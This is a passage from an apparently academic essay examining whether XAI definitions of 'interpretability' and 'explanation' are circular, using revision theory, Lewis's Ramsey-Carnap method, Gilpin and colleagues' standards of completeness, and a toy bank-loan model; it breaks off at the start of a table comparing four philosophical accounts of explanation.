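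In revision theory, a circular definition supplies a rule for improving guesses about where a word applies. The encyclopedia's article on definitions gives the example of a word that applies to Socrates, to Plato if it already applies to Plato, and to Aristotle if it does not already apply to Aristotle. Whatever the initial guess, the word applies to Socrates from the first revision onward. Plato keeps the status the initial guess gave him, while Aristotle's status changes with every revision. The definition therefore settles only the case of Socrates.

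Gupta notes in *Finite Circular Definitions* that the theory also covers definitions that depend on one another, so it applies to the XAI pair. The table shows what happens to some guesses about the network, the tree and the sentence when the sentence describes itself and there is no base clause.

| Initial guess: interpretable things | After one revision | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
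| $s$ | $t$, $s$ | $N$, $t$, $s$ | $N$, $t$, $s$ |
| $N$, $s$ | $t$, $s$ | $N$, $t$, $s$ | $N$, $t$, $s$ |
| $t$ | $N$ | none | none |
| $N$, $t$ | $N$ | none | none |

A guess leads to all three if it includes $s$ and to none otherwise. Revision only passes on the initial guess about the sentence $s$, so $s$ behaves like Plato. With the base clause, every guess leads to all three within three revisions.

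The definitions still have some content. Gupta counts a statement as valid if it holds in every guess that repeated revision eventually returns to. Here those guesses are "all three" and "none". The statement "the network is interpretable if and only if the sentence is" holds in both, so it is valid, but "the sentence is interpretable" is not valid because it fails in "none".

One objection to revision theory is that a meaningful word must divide the world into the things it applies to and the things it does not. The encyclopedia replies that this would also make vague words such as "bald" meaningless. *Truth and Circular Definitions*, Orilia and Varzi's largely favourable review of Gupta and Belnap's book, raises the more specific objection that the method seems to assume one of the initial guesses is correct. As a result, "this sentence is true or it is not" comes out true even for a paradoxical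 sentence, although neither half ever settles. Similarly, "$s$ is interpretable or it is not" would hold after every revision, and someone who thinks the definitions leave no fact to discover could reasonably object.

Gupta and Belnap's definition of truth also serves a different purpose from the XAI definitions. Orilia and Varzi quote their view that a definition should be judged only by how well it captures the notion in question. People already agree about the truth of many sentences, such as "snow is white", and the circular account of truth preserves those judgements because most of its instances do not mention truth on the right-hand side. Revision theory could make the XAI pair work only if the pair had similar settled cases, but it has none because every application of one definition leads back to the other.

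### Words inside reports of what people think

A definition can repeat the word it defines and still be usable if nobody has to apply that word to check the definition. A common example is that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. The word "red" appears on both sides, but an experimenter can find out how a thing looks by asking people, without first deciding whether it is red.

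The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone distinguished two kinds of circularity in 1997. An account is analytically circular if it uses the concept it is supposed to analyse. It is inferentially circular if people must know where the concept applies before they can tell whether the account's conditions hold. An analytically circular account can't reduce the concept to simpler ones, but it can still help people decide where the concept applies. This can happen when the account mentions the concept only in describing how things seem or what people believe, since such a description can be true whether or not the belief is true.

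In *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, Burgess (2008) argues that this test is too strict. He holds that the conditions under which many supposedly harmless definitions are true are inferentially circular, so the test would reject them. But people who use colour words are usually trying to establish that they have good enough grounds for calling a thing red, which takes less than establishing that it is red. Burgess concludes that definitions like the one of "red" are not inferentially circular when we judge them by the inferences people actually make.

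The XAI pair fails Humberstone's test. Lundberg and Lee require an explanation to *be* an interpretable approximation, so anyone applying their definition has to know whether the approximation is interpretable. The pair could pass if the condition were "loan officers judge the approximation to be interpretable". The bank could then show the officers a rule and count how many judge it interpretable.

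This would make the definition usable, but people can have good grounds for a judgement and still be wrong. For example, the earlier proxy approves applicants under 25, although the bank's model never receives their age. If the proxy's outputs always match the model's, loan officers who see only the outputs have good reason to accept it as an explanation. Burgess's standard might be enough for colours, because there is perhaps little more to being red than looking red in the right conditions. It is less suitable for explanations, which are also supposed to be correct about the model. The revised definition would therefore need a separate test of fidelity. The officers would also need to share a meaning of "interpretable" for their answers to be comparable.

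### Defining both words at once

Scientists often introduce several new words together in one theory, without defining any of them separately. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, argues that the theory itself can define them. He separates the new words from the old ones, which people understood before the theory appeared. The new words refer to whatever plays the roles that the theory describes using the old ones.

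Applied to XAI, the new words are "interpretability" and "explanation", and the old ones include "describes". Let $T[I,E]$ be the whole set of claims about the two. Lewis replaces the new words with variables, which gives $T[X,Y]$, and calls any things that satisfy the result a realization of the theory. He builds on two sentences that he names after the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap:

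- **Ramsey sentence:** $\exists X \exists Y\; T[X,Y]$. Some pair of things plays the two roles.
- **Carnap sentence:** $\exists X \exists Y\; T[X,Y] \rightarrow T[I,E]$. If any pair plays the two roles, then interpretability and explanation do.

Together, the two sentences are equivalent to the original theory. The Ramsey sentence makes the theory's claim about the world without using the new words, and the Carnap sentence connects the new words to that claim.

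Lewis then asks how many realizations there are. If there is exactly one, the new words refer to its parts. If there are none, they refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning materials gave off. If there are several, the Carnap sentence doesn't determine which one the words refer to. Lewis thinks any choice would be arbitrary, so he says the words refer to nothing here too.

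The XAI pair has two realizations among the network, tree and self-describing sentence. In one, nothing is interpretable and nothing explains anything. In the other, all three are interpretable, the tree explains the network, and the sentence explains both the tree and itself. If the XAI pair is the whole theory, "interpretability" and "explanation" therefore refer to nothing by Lewis's standard.

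Researchers can fix this by adding claims that connect the new words to old ones. Adding "Short English sentences are interpretable", for example, would leave only the second realization. But Lewis points out that each added claim also increases the risk that nothing satisfies the theory. Suppose researchers add two claims, that all decision trees are interpretable and that a person can work through any interpretable model in reasonable time. Nothing can then satisfy the theory, because a person can't work through a tree with thousands of branches in reasonable time. Lewis suggests that the words might still refer to whatever satisfies a slightly weaker version, but researchers would disagree about which claim to weaken. Zhang and colleagues would still count very deep trees as interpretable, while Lipton's test of simulatability excludes them.

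In 1967, three years before Lewis's article, the philosopher John Winnie published a proof that scientific theories cannot have exactly one realization. That would seem to leave Lewis's new words referring to nothing. Lewis accepts the proof but says it relies on letting some of the old words change their meaning when they apply to newly posited things. For example, Winnie would let the meaning of "is bigger than" vary for unobservable objects as long as it stayed the same for observable ones. Lewis keeps the meanings of the old words fixed. This reply would work for the XAI pair only if its old words had fixed meanings, but Palacio and colleagues found that some of the field's definitions rely on "understanding" without defining it.

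### Connecting concepts without reducing them

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson questioned whether basic concepts need definitions in simpler terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he held that people are entitled to use core concepts such as space, person and causation without reducing them to anything supposedly more acceptable. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, describes his alternative as "connective" analysis, which works out how concepts fit together and can be circular in a wide sense without being faulty.

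Strawson's *Analysis and Metaphysics* (1992) compares the philosopher's work to writing a grammar. When Queen Isabella of Castile received the first grammar of Castilian, she asked what use it was. She already spoke the language correctly, although she could not have stated its rules. Strawson thinks people master many concepts, including explanation, in the same way. Hardly anyone has had to be told what "the reason why" means in their own language.

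This defence suits "explanation" better than "interpretable model", because a philosopher has less established practice to describe for the second term. Loan officers explained decisions long before they had computers, whereas "interpretable model" is a technical phrase whose users disagree about basic cases, such as large decision trees.

The XAI definitions of interpretability and explanation also connect the two terms to too few other concepts. A more useful account might connect explanation to causes, prediction and the questions people ask. It might include the claim that someone who can explain why a bank refused an applicant can usually say what would have changed the decision. Researchers could test that claim, even if no single connection defined "explanation".

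McGinn, in *Types of Metaphysics*, objects to Strawson's wider project of describing how people think about the world. He compares it to a "descriptive physics" that reports people's beliefs about physical things, which might interest an anthropologist but would not be physics, because the beliefs could be false. The objection is weaker against a description of what a word means, since meaning depends partly on use, than it is when researchers want to know whether a particular account really explains a model. A study of usage could show that most researchers call "approve whenever there is a guarantor" an explanation, but not whether they are right to ignore the applicant for whom the rule fails.

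## Gilpin and colleagues: explanation as the link between input and output

It would be easier to decide whether "approve whenever there is a guarantor" explains the bank's model if the definition of explanation specified something in the model to compare the rule with. One candidate is the way the model gets from an input to an output. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of methods for making deep neural networks understandable, discusses this candidate.

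### The definitions of 2018

Gilpin and colleagues note that authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and they argue for distinguishing the two. They loosely define interpretability as the science of comprehending what a model did or might have done. They think people need more than this before they can trust a black box. For them, explainability requires models that can summarize the reasons for their behaviour, gain users' trust or give insight into the causes of their decisions. People should also be able to question and audit such models. They write that "explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true."

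The section headed "What is an Explanation?" concentrates on why-questions and gives no one-sentence definition. According to Gilpin and colleagues, if people can phrase what they want to know about an algorithm as a why-question, they can tell they have their answer when they can no longer keep asking why. They also mention why-should questions. Someone who asks "Why should the bank refuse this man?" wants a justification of the rule itself, whereas someone who asks "Why did the bank refuse him?" is asking about the loan table.

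They then give two standards for judging an explanation.

- **Interpretability.** The goal is to describe the internals of a system in a way that humans can understand. Success depends on the user's cognition, knowledge and biases. The descriptions must be simple enough for a person to understand and must use words that mean something to that person.
- **Completeness.** The goal is to describe the operation of a system accurately. An explanation is more complete when it allows people to anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

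Anyone with access to a self-contained program such as a deep network can give a perfectly complete explanation of it by revealing every parameter and mathematical operation, but hardly anyone could use that explanation. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about $5 \times 10^7$ parameters and performs about $10^{10}$ operations to classify one image. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 300 years to work through them.

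Gilpin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off in which the most accurate explanations are hard to understand and the easiest to understand have little predictive power. Three explanations of the loan model illustrate this trade-off.

| Account of the loan model | Inputs mentioned | Rows predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| Approve whenever there is a guarantor | 1 | 7 of 8 |
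| Approve if there is a good income and no past default, or if there is a guarantor | 3 | 8 of 8 |

Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging a method by its whole curve, from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, rather than by a single point. The loan model is an easy case because its complete rule is short enough for anyone to read, so the trade-off does not hold for every model. Gilpin (2020) still lists whether anyone can prove the trade-off as an open question in *Explaining Explanations*, a set of slides with the same title as the paper.

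Gilpin and colleagues also give ethical reasons for this recommendation. They cite Herman's warning that people who rate explanations are biased towards simple ones, so researchers who rely on ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They consider it fundamentally unethical to present a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. A bank would do this if it told applicants that it approves everyone with a guarantor but didn't mention that it also approves some people who don't have one.

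### Processing, representation and systems that explain themselves

Gilpin and colleagues sort methods by what they explain. Explanations of processing answer the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" They compare this to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of the steps it takes during one run. Researchers can build a proxy model to do this, or make a salience map, which marks the parts of an input that matter most. One way to make such a map is to cover different parts of a photograph in turn and record how the network's output changes.

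Explanations of representation answer "What information does the network contain?", which is more like explaining a program's data structures. Researchers can study a whole layer (ResNet has about 100), a single unit or a combination of units. Network dissection, for example, measures how well individual units pick out objects, parts, textures and colours.

The taxonomy's remaining group is networks designed to explain themselves. Some learn from human-written explanations to produce a sentence containing "because". One such network, which answers questions about pictures, generates this sentence only after it has chosen its answer. Gilpin and colleagues warn that such a system can give a reasonable explanation for a decision it reached by unreasonable rules.

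Only explanations of processing directly concern the link between input and output. Someone who learns that a certain unit responds to wheels knows something about the network, but not why it labelled a particular photograph "bus". Defining explanation in general as this link extends the paper's account of one group of explanations to all of them.

### How the link could break the circle

Gilpin and colleagues never mention a circular definition. They quote Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability in a review of related work, and say only that they themselves focus on explainability. They say they aim to define key terms, set best practices and propose ways of evaluating explanations. The idea that their account could break the circle comes from a later reading of the paper.

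Palacio and colleagues, by contrast, try to prevent "any kind of circular definition" by requiring the explanandum to refer to objects or symbols that are self-evidently true. A model's inputs and outputs come close to meeting this requirement. Anyone can record that the bank's program received "good income, past default, no guarantor" and returned "refuse" without first deciding whether the program is interpretable.

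The reading amounts to a pair of definitions, though Gilpin and colleagues do not write them down. Let $f$ be a model, $x$ an input, $y$ an account and $h$ an audience. $E(y,f,x)$ means that $y$ explains the model's output for $x$, and $I(f,h)$ means that the model is interpretable for that audience:

$$E(y,f,x) \iff y \text{ correctly states how } f \text{ gets from } x \text{ to } f(x)$$

$$I(f,h) \iff \text{for every } x \text{ there is a } y \text{ such that } E(y,f,x) \text{ and } h \text{ understands } y$$

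Interpretability depends on explanation here, but not the reverse. Substituting the first line into the second removes $E$, and the result contains neither defined word. The first line therefore serves as a base clause. The two definitions still rely on people knowing what "how $f$ gets from $x$ to $f(x)$" and "understands" mean.

Gilpin and colleagues also say that interpretable models are not always explainable, though explainable models are interpretable. This is hard to reconcile with the circular definition. If an interpretable model were simply one that somebody can explain, every interpretable model would be explainable.

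### How later papers report the proposal

Later authors disagree about the paper's position. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, distinguishes three views of how interpretability relates to explainability: some authors make interpretability a precondition of explainability, some use the words as synonyms, and Gilpin and colleagues hold that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) fairly summarizes Gilpin and colleagues as defining interpretability as a part of explainability. But Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, cite them as using "explainable" as a synonym of "interpretable", a usage that the paper reports and then argues against.

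Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets*, credit Gilpin and colleagues with Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. One paragraph later, they correctly report what Gilpin and colleagues wrote about describing a system's internals. A reader who relied on the misattribution would think that Gilpin and colleagues' 2018 paper defines interpretability through explaining, which is half of the circular definition.

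Some authors also use the link between input and output to describe interpretability. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, correctly reports that Gilpin and colleagues tie explanation to why-questions. He then concludes that interpretability answers "why?" by relating inputs to outputs, while explainability answers "how?" by describing the model's internal procedure. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* likewise counts a model as interpretable if it highlights some link between inputs and outputs, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) associates interpretability with cause and effect between inputs and outputs. In *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019), however, explainability depends on how well a recipient understands the relationship between input and prediction.

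The link between input and output therefore does not by itself distinguish interpretability from explanation. An author can still avoid a circular definition by using the link to define one word and then defining the other in terms of the first, but readers who combine papers that made opposite choices will be confused again.

### A table with a billion rows

If an explanation only has to state which output goes with which input, the eight-row loan table explains the bank's model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes this as understanding how a function works "in a tabular sense". The table is as complete as an explanation can be by Gilpin and colleagues' test of anticipation, because it gives the decision for every kind of applicant.

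Each extra yes/no input doubles the number of rows. A model with 30 such inputs needs $2^{30}$ (1,073,741,824) rows, which would take about 34 years to read at one row per second. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 100 inputs, so its table needs more than $10^{30}$ rows. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) notes that seeing how the output would change with any change of input may require unlimited computing power.

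The billion-row table has the same form as the small one and is just as accurate. If the small table is an explanation because it states the link between input and output, the large one is too. Many people would deny that the large table is an explanation because nobody could take it all in, but that objection is about whether people can understand the table.

A single row is also an unsatisfactory explanation, even though anyone could find it quickly in a well-ordered table. It would list an applicant's 30 answers and the decision "refuse", which the applicant already knew. Gilpin and colleagues ask why this input leads to that output, and the row shows only that it does.

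Comparing rows is more useful. For each row in the billion-row table, only 30 others differ from it in exactly one answer. A bank could check all 30 and tell a refused applicant which single changes would have led to approval. This uses only the link between inputs and outputs, and it remains practical even when the whole table is far too long to read. But the bank has to choose which rows to report, and the table provides no basis for that choice.

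### Two programs with the same table

The bank could compute its decisions in two ways:

- **The routes program** approves if (*a* and *b*) or *c*. An applicant needs one of two routes to approval: a good income with no past default, or a guarantor.
- **The requirements program** approves if (*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*). An applicant must meet two requirements: a good income or a guarantor, and no past default or a guarantor.

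Both programs give the same decision in all eight rows, but they reach it by different steps. In the routes program, an applicant with a good income, a past default and no guarantor fails on both routes. In the requirements program, her income satisfies one requirement and she fails only the other. If an explanation of processing is like an execution trace, her refusal has a different explanation in each program.

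The difference affects anyone who has to change the program. Suppose the bank decides that a guarantor should no longer make up for a past default. In the requirements program, a developer can delete "or *c*" from the second requirement. In the routes program, no deletion has this effect, so the developer would have to add the condition that a guarantor helps only applicants with no past default.

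Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) name this difference in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*. They call a sentence in a formal language a syntactic explanation. Their example of a semantic explanation is the truth-function of such a sentence, which a table can display. The two loan formulas are different syntactic explanations with the same semantic explanation.

Gilpin and colleagues' standard of completeness does not clearly distinguish the two formulas. Both are fully complete in the sense that they allow people to anticipate every decision. But completeness is also supposed to mean describing the system's operation accurately, and only one formula accurately describes the steps of the program the bank runs.

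Researchers usually cannot tell how a trained network computes its outputs by reading the code. According to *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs often remains unknown. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, give the example of telling pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon. A network could use anatomy (stripes and gills) or habitat (savannas and rivers), and a photograph of a zebra standing in a river might reveal which. The bank's two programs are different because they agree on every possible input, so no applicant could reveal which one the bank uses.

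### What LIME can find out

LIME, a local proxy method, is one of Gilpin and colleagues' main examples of explaining processing. It relies only on inputs and outputs, since it varies an input, records the black box's output for each variation, and fits a linear model to the results.

A simplified version is possible by hand. Take the applicant with a good income, no past default and no guarantor, whom the bank approves, and change one answer at a time. The bank would refuse her without the good income, refuse her with a past default, and still approve her with a guarantor. If 1 stands for "yes" and "approve" and 0 for "no" and "refuse", the linear formula that fits all four results is:

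$$g(a,b,c) = -1 + a + b + 0 \cdot c$$

For the original applicant it gives $-1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1$, which means approval. LIME itself would normally use more variations.

The formula gives equal credit to the income and the clean record, and none to the guarantor. That is reasonable for this applicant, since adding a guarantor would change nothing. But the formula fails for someone with a guarantor, a low income and a past default. It gives that person −1, lower than the score of either refused neighbour, although the bank approves them.

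The formula also matches the nearby outputs by adding points, which neither of the bank's programs does. Given the same variations, LIME would return the same formula for both programs, because their outputs would be the same. The same limit applies to any method that uses only outputs. Some other methods in Gilpin and colleagues' survey examine a network's parts. For example, one kind of rule extraction converts individual neurons into if-then rules. Another kind treats the network as a black box and finds patterns between its inputs and outputs.

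In introducing their taxonomy, Gilpin and colleagues say that some explanations are "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes" and emulate the processing to connect inputs with outputs. This is hard to reconcile with their comparison to an execution trace, which records the steps the program actually took.

Anyone who defines explanation as the link between input and output must therefore choose between two meanings of "link." If the link is only the match between inputs and outputs, LIME's formula is a local explanation, but so is any other rule that gives the same outputs for nearby inputs. If the link is the steps between them, the definition distinguishes the bank's two programs, but LIME, one of the field's best-known explanation methods, does not explain either one.

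### Whether "understandable" comes back

Requiring the actual steps excludes the uninformative table row without mentioning people. But it does not exclude a full record of the $10^{10}$ operations by which ResNet labels a photograph "boat". That record correctly shows how the input leads to the output. A computer can process it easily, so anyone who says it is too long to be an explanation has to specify for whom. If they mean it is too long for a person to understand, they have made understanding part of the definition of explanation.

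Many definitions of explanation openly refer to human understanding or interpretability. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) first says that an explanation answers "why?" and need not capture a model's full behaviour, then defines it as a tool to help humans understand certain aspects of a model. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) describes post hoc methods as creating a "simplified and interpretable model" from the relation between feature values and the prediction. This description starts from the link between input and output but still relies on the word "interpretable".

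Gilpin takes a similar step in her 2020 slides, where she states that an explanation needs both interpretability and completeness. In the 2018 paper, the two are standards for evaluating an explanation, so an account that does badly on one can still be an explanation. In the slides, an account must be interpretable to count as an explanation.

This restores only half of the circle. The other half would require interpretability to depend on explanation, but both the paper and the slides define interpretability in terms of describing a system's internals in an understandable way. The definitions would be circular only if describing something understandably were the same as explaining it.

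Describing a network's internals does not always explain its output. "ResNet has about 50 million parameters" describes the internals in words that most people understand, but it does not explain why the network labelled a photograph "boat". The example also suggests that the definition of interpretability is too generous, since such a trivial description satisfies it. Gilpin and colleagues could require the description to show how the internals produce the output, but then "describe" would mean nearly the same as "explain". They would do better to let completeness exclude the trivial description, because knowing the number of parameters does not help anyone anticipate the network's labels.

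Rizzo and colleagues divide an explanation into evidence, which includes information about the input-output mapping, and the meaning that people attach to it. On their view, even the full record of operations would not be an explanation on its own, and the loan table is evidence until somebody interprets it. They also note that "to interpret" can mean either "to explain" or "to understand something as having a particular meaning". They adopt the second sense, which avoids leading directly back to "explain".

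### Keeping the two standards separate

The 2018 paper can leave understanding out of its definition of explanation and use understanding only to judge an explanation's quality. The billion-row table is then a perfectly complete explanation that is almost impossible to understand. This fits the paper's remark that revealing all of a network's parameters gives a perfectly complete explanation.

The two standards measure different things. Zhong notes that LIME's scores can be mathematically sound but unintelligible to a user if they refer to latent features, which are quantities a model computes internally. Conversely, the proxy that used applicants' ages is easy to understand but wrong about how the bank's model works.

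This would partly settle the dispute between the two teams over "approve whenever there is a guarantor". They could agree that the rule is an explanation of the bank's model, is easy to understand, and fails for one kind of applicant. But "approve everyone" would also count as an explanation, as it did under the 2017 definitions, because the paper sets no minimum for either standard.

Separate standards also create a problem for the claim that explainable models are interpretable by default. The parameters and operations of any deep network are a perfectly complete explanation of it. If having an explanation made a model explainable, every network would be explainable and therefore interpretable, and there would be little left for XAI to do. To avoid this result, Gilpin and colleagues need a further requirement for explainable models, and the natural one is that users can understand the explanation.

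### When the asker has no further "why"

Gilpin and colleagues' remark about why-questions gives a minimum standard for explanation without using the word "understandable". An answer is sufficient once the person who asked can no longer ask why. A bank could observe this without deciding whether its model is interpretable. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because she has a past default and no guarantor, and she has no more questions, it has explained its decision to her.

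A developer might still ask why the program uses past defaults, and a regulator might ask why the income threshold is so high. The answers would concern the training data or the bank's past losses, which lie outside the link between input and output.

A given method may not answer every question about the link between input and output. Gilpin's lecture slides, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, list what different methods can and cannot answer. Visual cues can address why a particular input leads to a particular output, but not why those inputs were important or how someone could change the output. By the paper's test, someone who wants to know these things does not yet have a full answer. Comparing rows in the loan table does show how someone could change the output, so the limitation is specific to the method.

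The test also depends on what "can no longer" means. If no further question can be possible, no explanation passes, because people can ask why about any answer. If the asker only has to be satisfied, the test may favor wrong answers. Corrêa de Araújo and colleagues describe a well-known model that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. "Because there is snow" correctly describes what the model did, but most people would then ask why snow should matter, whereas a false answer about the shape of the animal's ears might satisfy them.

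### The ambiguity of "explanation"

In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022), Gilpin and different co-authors, including Paley, cite evidence against relying on satisfaction. A 1978 study by Langer and colleagues found that people accept "placebic" information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. For example, an applicant might accept "We refused your application because it did not meet our conditions for approval" and ask nothing more, although the sentence adds almost nothing to the news of the refusal. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that evaluation must go beyond whether people accept an explanation.

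The 2022 paper calls "explanation" a suitcase word, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings that people interpret differently in different contexts. It does not propose a single meaning. Researchers switch between the technical and everyday senses, so they build systems whose outputs fit some technical definition but do not serve the people who receive them.

Gilpin and colleagues instead ask what an explanation is for, who will receive it and what the system can explain. They give the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer may want to know how the system interpreted its inputs. The passenger may need to know that the car hit the wall to save a life, and a court may want to know who is responsible for the damage. The developer's question is close to the 2018 question about input and output, but a court could know every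 step of the computation and still not know who is responsible.

They describe four capabilities of a system. Interpretability is how understandable the system's output is to the audience, and accuracy is whether the explanation is correct. Elaborateness is how detailed the explanation is. Faithfulness is how well the explanation describes the underlying model, and the paper equates this with what the 2018 paper called completeness.

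This definition of interpretability does not use the word "explain", so it avoids the circular definition. It relies on "understandable", which the paper does not define further.

The problem of the two loan programs remains. Gilpin and colleagues also describe faithfulness as how well an explanation covers a system's decisions, and they imagine a method that is "85% faithful" and fails the other 15% of the time. If coverage means predicting the decisions correctly, both formulas for the loan model are 100% faithful, whichever program the bank runs.

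They want systems to come with something like a nutrition label stating an explanation's purpose and its scores on the four capabilities. In a table of ideal levels for different audiences, they suggest high faithfulness for developers and regulators, medium for users, and low for people affected by a decision, for whom the explanation is meant to provide confidence. That last recommendation conflicts with their own warning against untrustworthy systems that people trust. It also seems to conflict with the 2018 objection to simplified descriptions whose limitations users cannot understand. A label could reduce the conflict by stating those limitations. For "approve whenever there is a guarantor", it could state that the rule is right for seven of the eight kinds of applicant, but an applicant with a good income, no past default and no guarantor would also need to know that she is the exception.

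## Definitions that start from explanation

A label with scores is only useful once people agree that the thing it describes is an explanation. Several proposals try to settle that first by defining explanation without the word "interpretable", and then defining interpretation or interpretability in terms of explanation. This avoids the circle unless another word in the definition of explanation, most likely "understandable", leads back to interpretability.

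### Describing undisputed facts

Palacio and colleagues try to avoid a circular definition by starting from facts that nobody disputes. For a neural network, these include the value of every parameter, the equations that connect them, and the gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if its input changed slightly.

They first define explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts", and add that the description must make it easier for a person to understand something related to those facts. They then define interpretation as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)". For example, SHAP can give a value to each pixel in a photograph of a chicken. Concluding from high values on the beak that the network detected the beak is an interpretation.

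In the loan example, the undisputed facts are the eight rows of the table. An analyst could describe them by pairing rows that differ in only one factor. Adding a guarantor changes the decision in three of four pairs, while improving the income changes it in only one of four, as does removing a past default. These counts are an explanation if they help someone see a pattern in the table. "The bank relies mainly on guarantors" is an interpretation of the counts. So is "the bank is unfair to people without rich relatives", which an auditor might dispute.

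The facts provide a base clause, but the definition also depends on "understanding", a word that Palacio and colleagues criticise other authors for leaving undefined. They don't define it either. They do say that the same mechanism always supports understanding: a description of facts, followed by the assignment of meaning to that description. If a reader treats this remark as a definition, the circle returns with an extra step:

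1. An explanation is a description of facts that helps people understand.
2. To understand is to describe facts and then interpret the description.
3. To interpret is to assign meaning to an explanation.

The definitions would no longer be circular if line 3 defined interpreting as assigning meaning to any description, whether or not the description explains anything. An explanation would then be a description that helps people understand once they have interpreted it. This would make explanation depend on interpretation, the reverse of what Palacio and colleagues wrote.

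Palacio and colleagues also claim that their definition guarantees fidelity, because an explanation applies a well-defined function to true facts. This seems too strong. The earlier proxy that used applicants' ages matched all of the bank's actual decisions but misrepresented how the bank made them. They also report that maliciously trained networks can easily fool LIME and SHAP, although both methods start from a model's real outputs.

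### Fixing the form of an explanation

Zhang and colleagues rely less on the reader's understanding, because they specify what an explanation should look like. Ideally, it should consist of if-then rules, in terms that come from knowledge of the subject. They rank rules first, then accounts of what particular neurons respond to, then scores for the input features, and finally similar examples.

Their wording could make the definition circular again, because they use "understandability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, so "understandable terms" would mean "interpretable terms". Their list of suitable terms for each field, such as colours and objects instead of pixels for images, prevents this. A researcher can apply the list without knowing what "interpretable" means, so the list and the rule form together act as a base clause.

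The definition separates models more by the vocabulary of their inputs than by how hard they are to follow. The bank's rule meets it, and so do the eight-row table and the billion-row table, since each row is an if-then rule. A computer could print a billion-row table for any network with 30 yes/no inputs. If those inputs have familiar names such as "guarantor", the network counts as interpretable, however complex it is inside. The rule "if pixel 4,017 is dark, label the image 'boat'" does not meet the definition, although a child could follow it.

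Zhang and colleagues would probably accept the billion rules as an explanation, since they accept the Linux source code and very deep decision trees. They could set a maximum length, but they would need to base it on what people can manage, and it would exclude some of those trees. A length limit would also not ensure accuracy. The rule "Approve every applicant" is short and has the right form and terms, even if the network it is meant to explain rejects many applicants. Zhang and colleagues do say that explanations should concern a network's inner workings and its mapping from inputs to outputs, but their definition sets no minimum fidelity.

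### Evidence and a hypothesis about it

Accuracy has a clearer place in the division, mentioned earlier, between evidence from a model and the meaning people give it. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, define an explanation as the output of an "interpretation function" applied to some evidence, which answers a user's why-question. In symbols:

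$$e = \xi(x, \hat{y}, M), \qquad E = g(e, x, \hat{y}, M)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the input and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. The method $\xi$ extracts the evidence $e$, which can be any objective information from the model, such as its parameters or gradients. The interpretation $g$ assigns meaning to the evidence, producing the explanation $E$.

Read literally, the definitions are circular, because an explanation is the output of an interpretation and an interpretation is a function that maps evidence "into explanations". But Rizzo and colleagues also describe an interpretation as a hypothesis about the role of the evidence, and say that a good one is testable. If that description replaces the circular wording, an explanation can be defined without using either term, as a claim about how the model uses some evidence, offered in answer to a why-question.

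The earlier LIME formula for an approved applicant shows why the hypothesis matters. It gave the guarantor a weight of zero, and someone could form two different hypotheses from that evidence. One is that a guarantor would make no difference to this applicant, which is true, and the other is that the bank ignores guarantors, which is false.

Rizzo and colleagues call an interpretation faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model does at each step. They suggest one possible score for the whole explanation:

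$$\Phi = \sum_i \varepsilon_i \phi_i$$

The weight $\varepsilon_i$ reflects how much the evidence bears on step $i$, and $\phi_i$ measures how faithfully the interpretation describes that step. Suppose the bank runs the routes program, which first checks for a good income with no past default, then approves the applicant if that check passed or the applicant has a guarantor. The hypothesis that the bank ignores guarantors gets the first step right and the second wrong. With equal weights of ½, it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. In a real network, researchers would still have to decide how to score each step.

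An obvious objection to this definition is that it allows false claims to be explanations. Rizzo and colleagues accept this and treat faithfulness as a separate property. They discuss attention weights, which are numbers a network uses to combine parts of its input. Researchers commonly took these weights to show how important each word was to the output, but Rizzo and colleagues report that later research disproved this. Under their definition, the earlier papers still gave explanations, but unfaithful ones. They warn that an unfaithful explanation can deceive users if it is plausible, meaning that it fits how users think the model works.

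They use "understandable" in their account of explainability but not in their definition of explanation. On that account, a model is explainable to the extent that the explanations offered to its users are effective. They therefore reject the idea that some models are intrinsically interpretable. The coefficients of a linear model describe it completely, but a person without training may find them no clearer than a black box. Explainability thus depends on both the explanation and the audience. This is not circular, but much of the meaning depends on what counts as "effective".

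### Four existing accounts of explanation

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that XAI researchers did not need to invent a definition of explanation. Philosophers of science had been developing accounts of it since the 1940s, and the paper applies four of them to neural networks. The table applies the same four to an approved loan applicant who has a guarantor and no past default.

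| Account | What an explanation must do | The loan approval |
|---|---|---|
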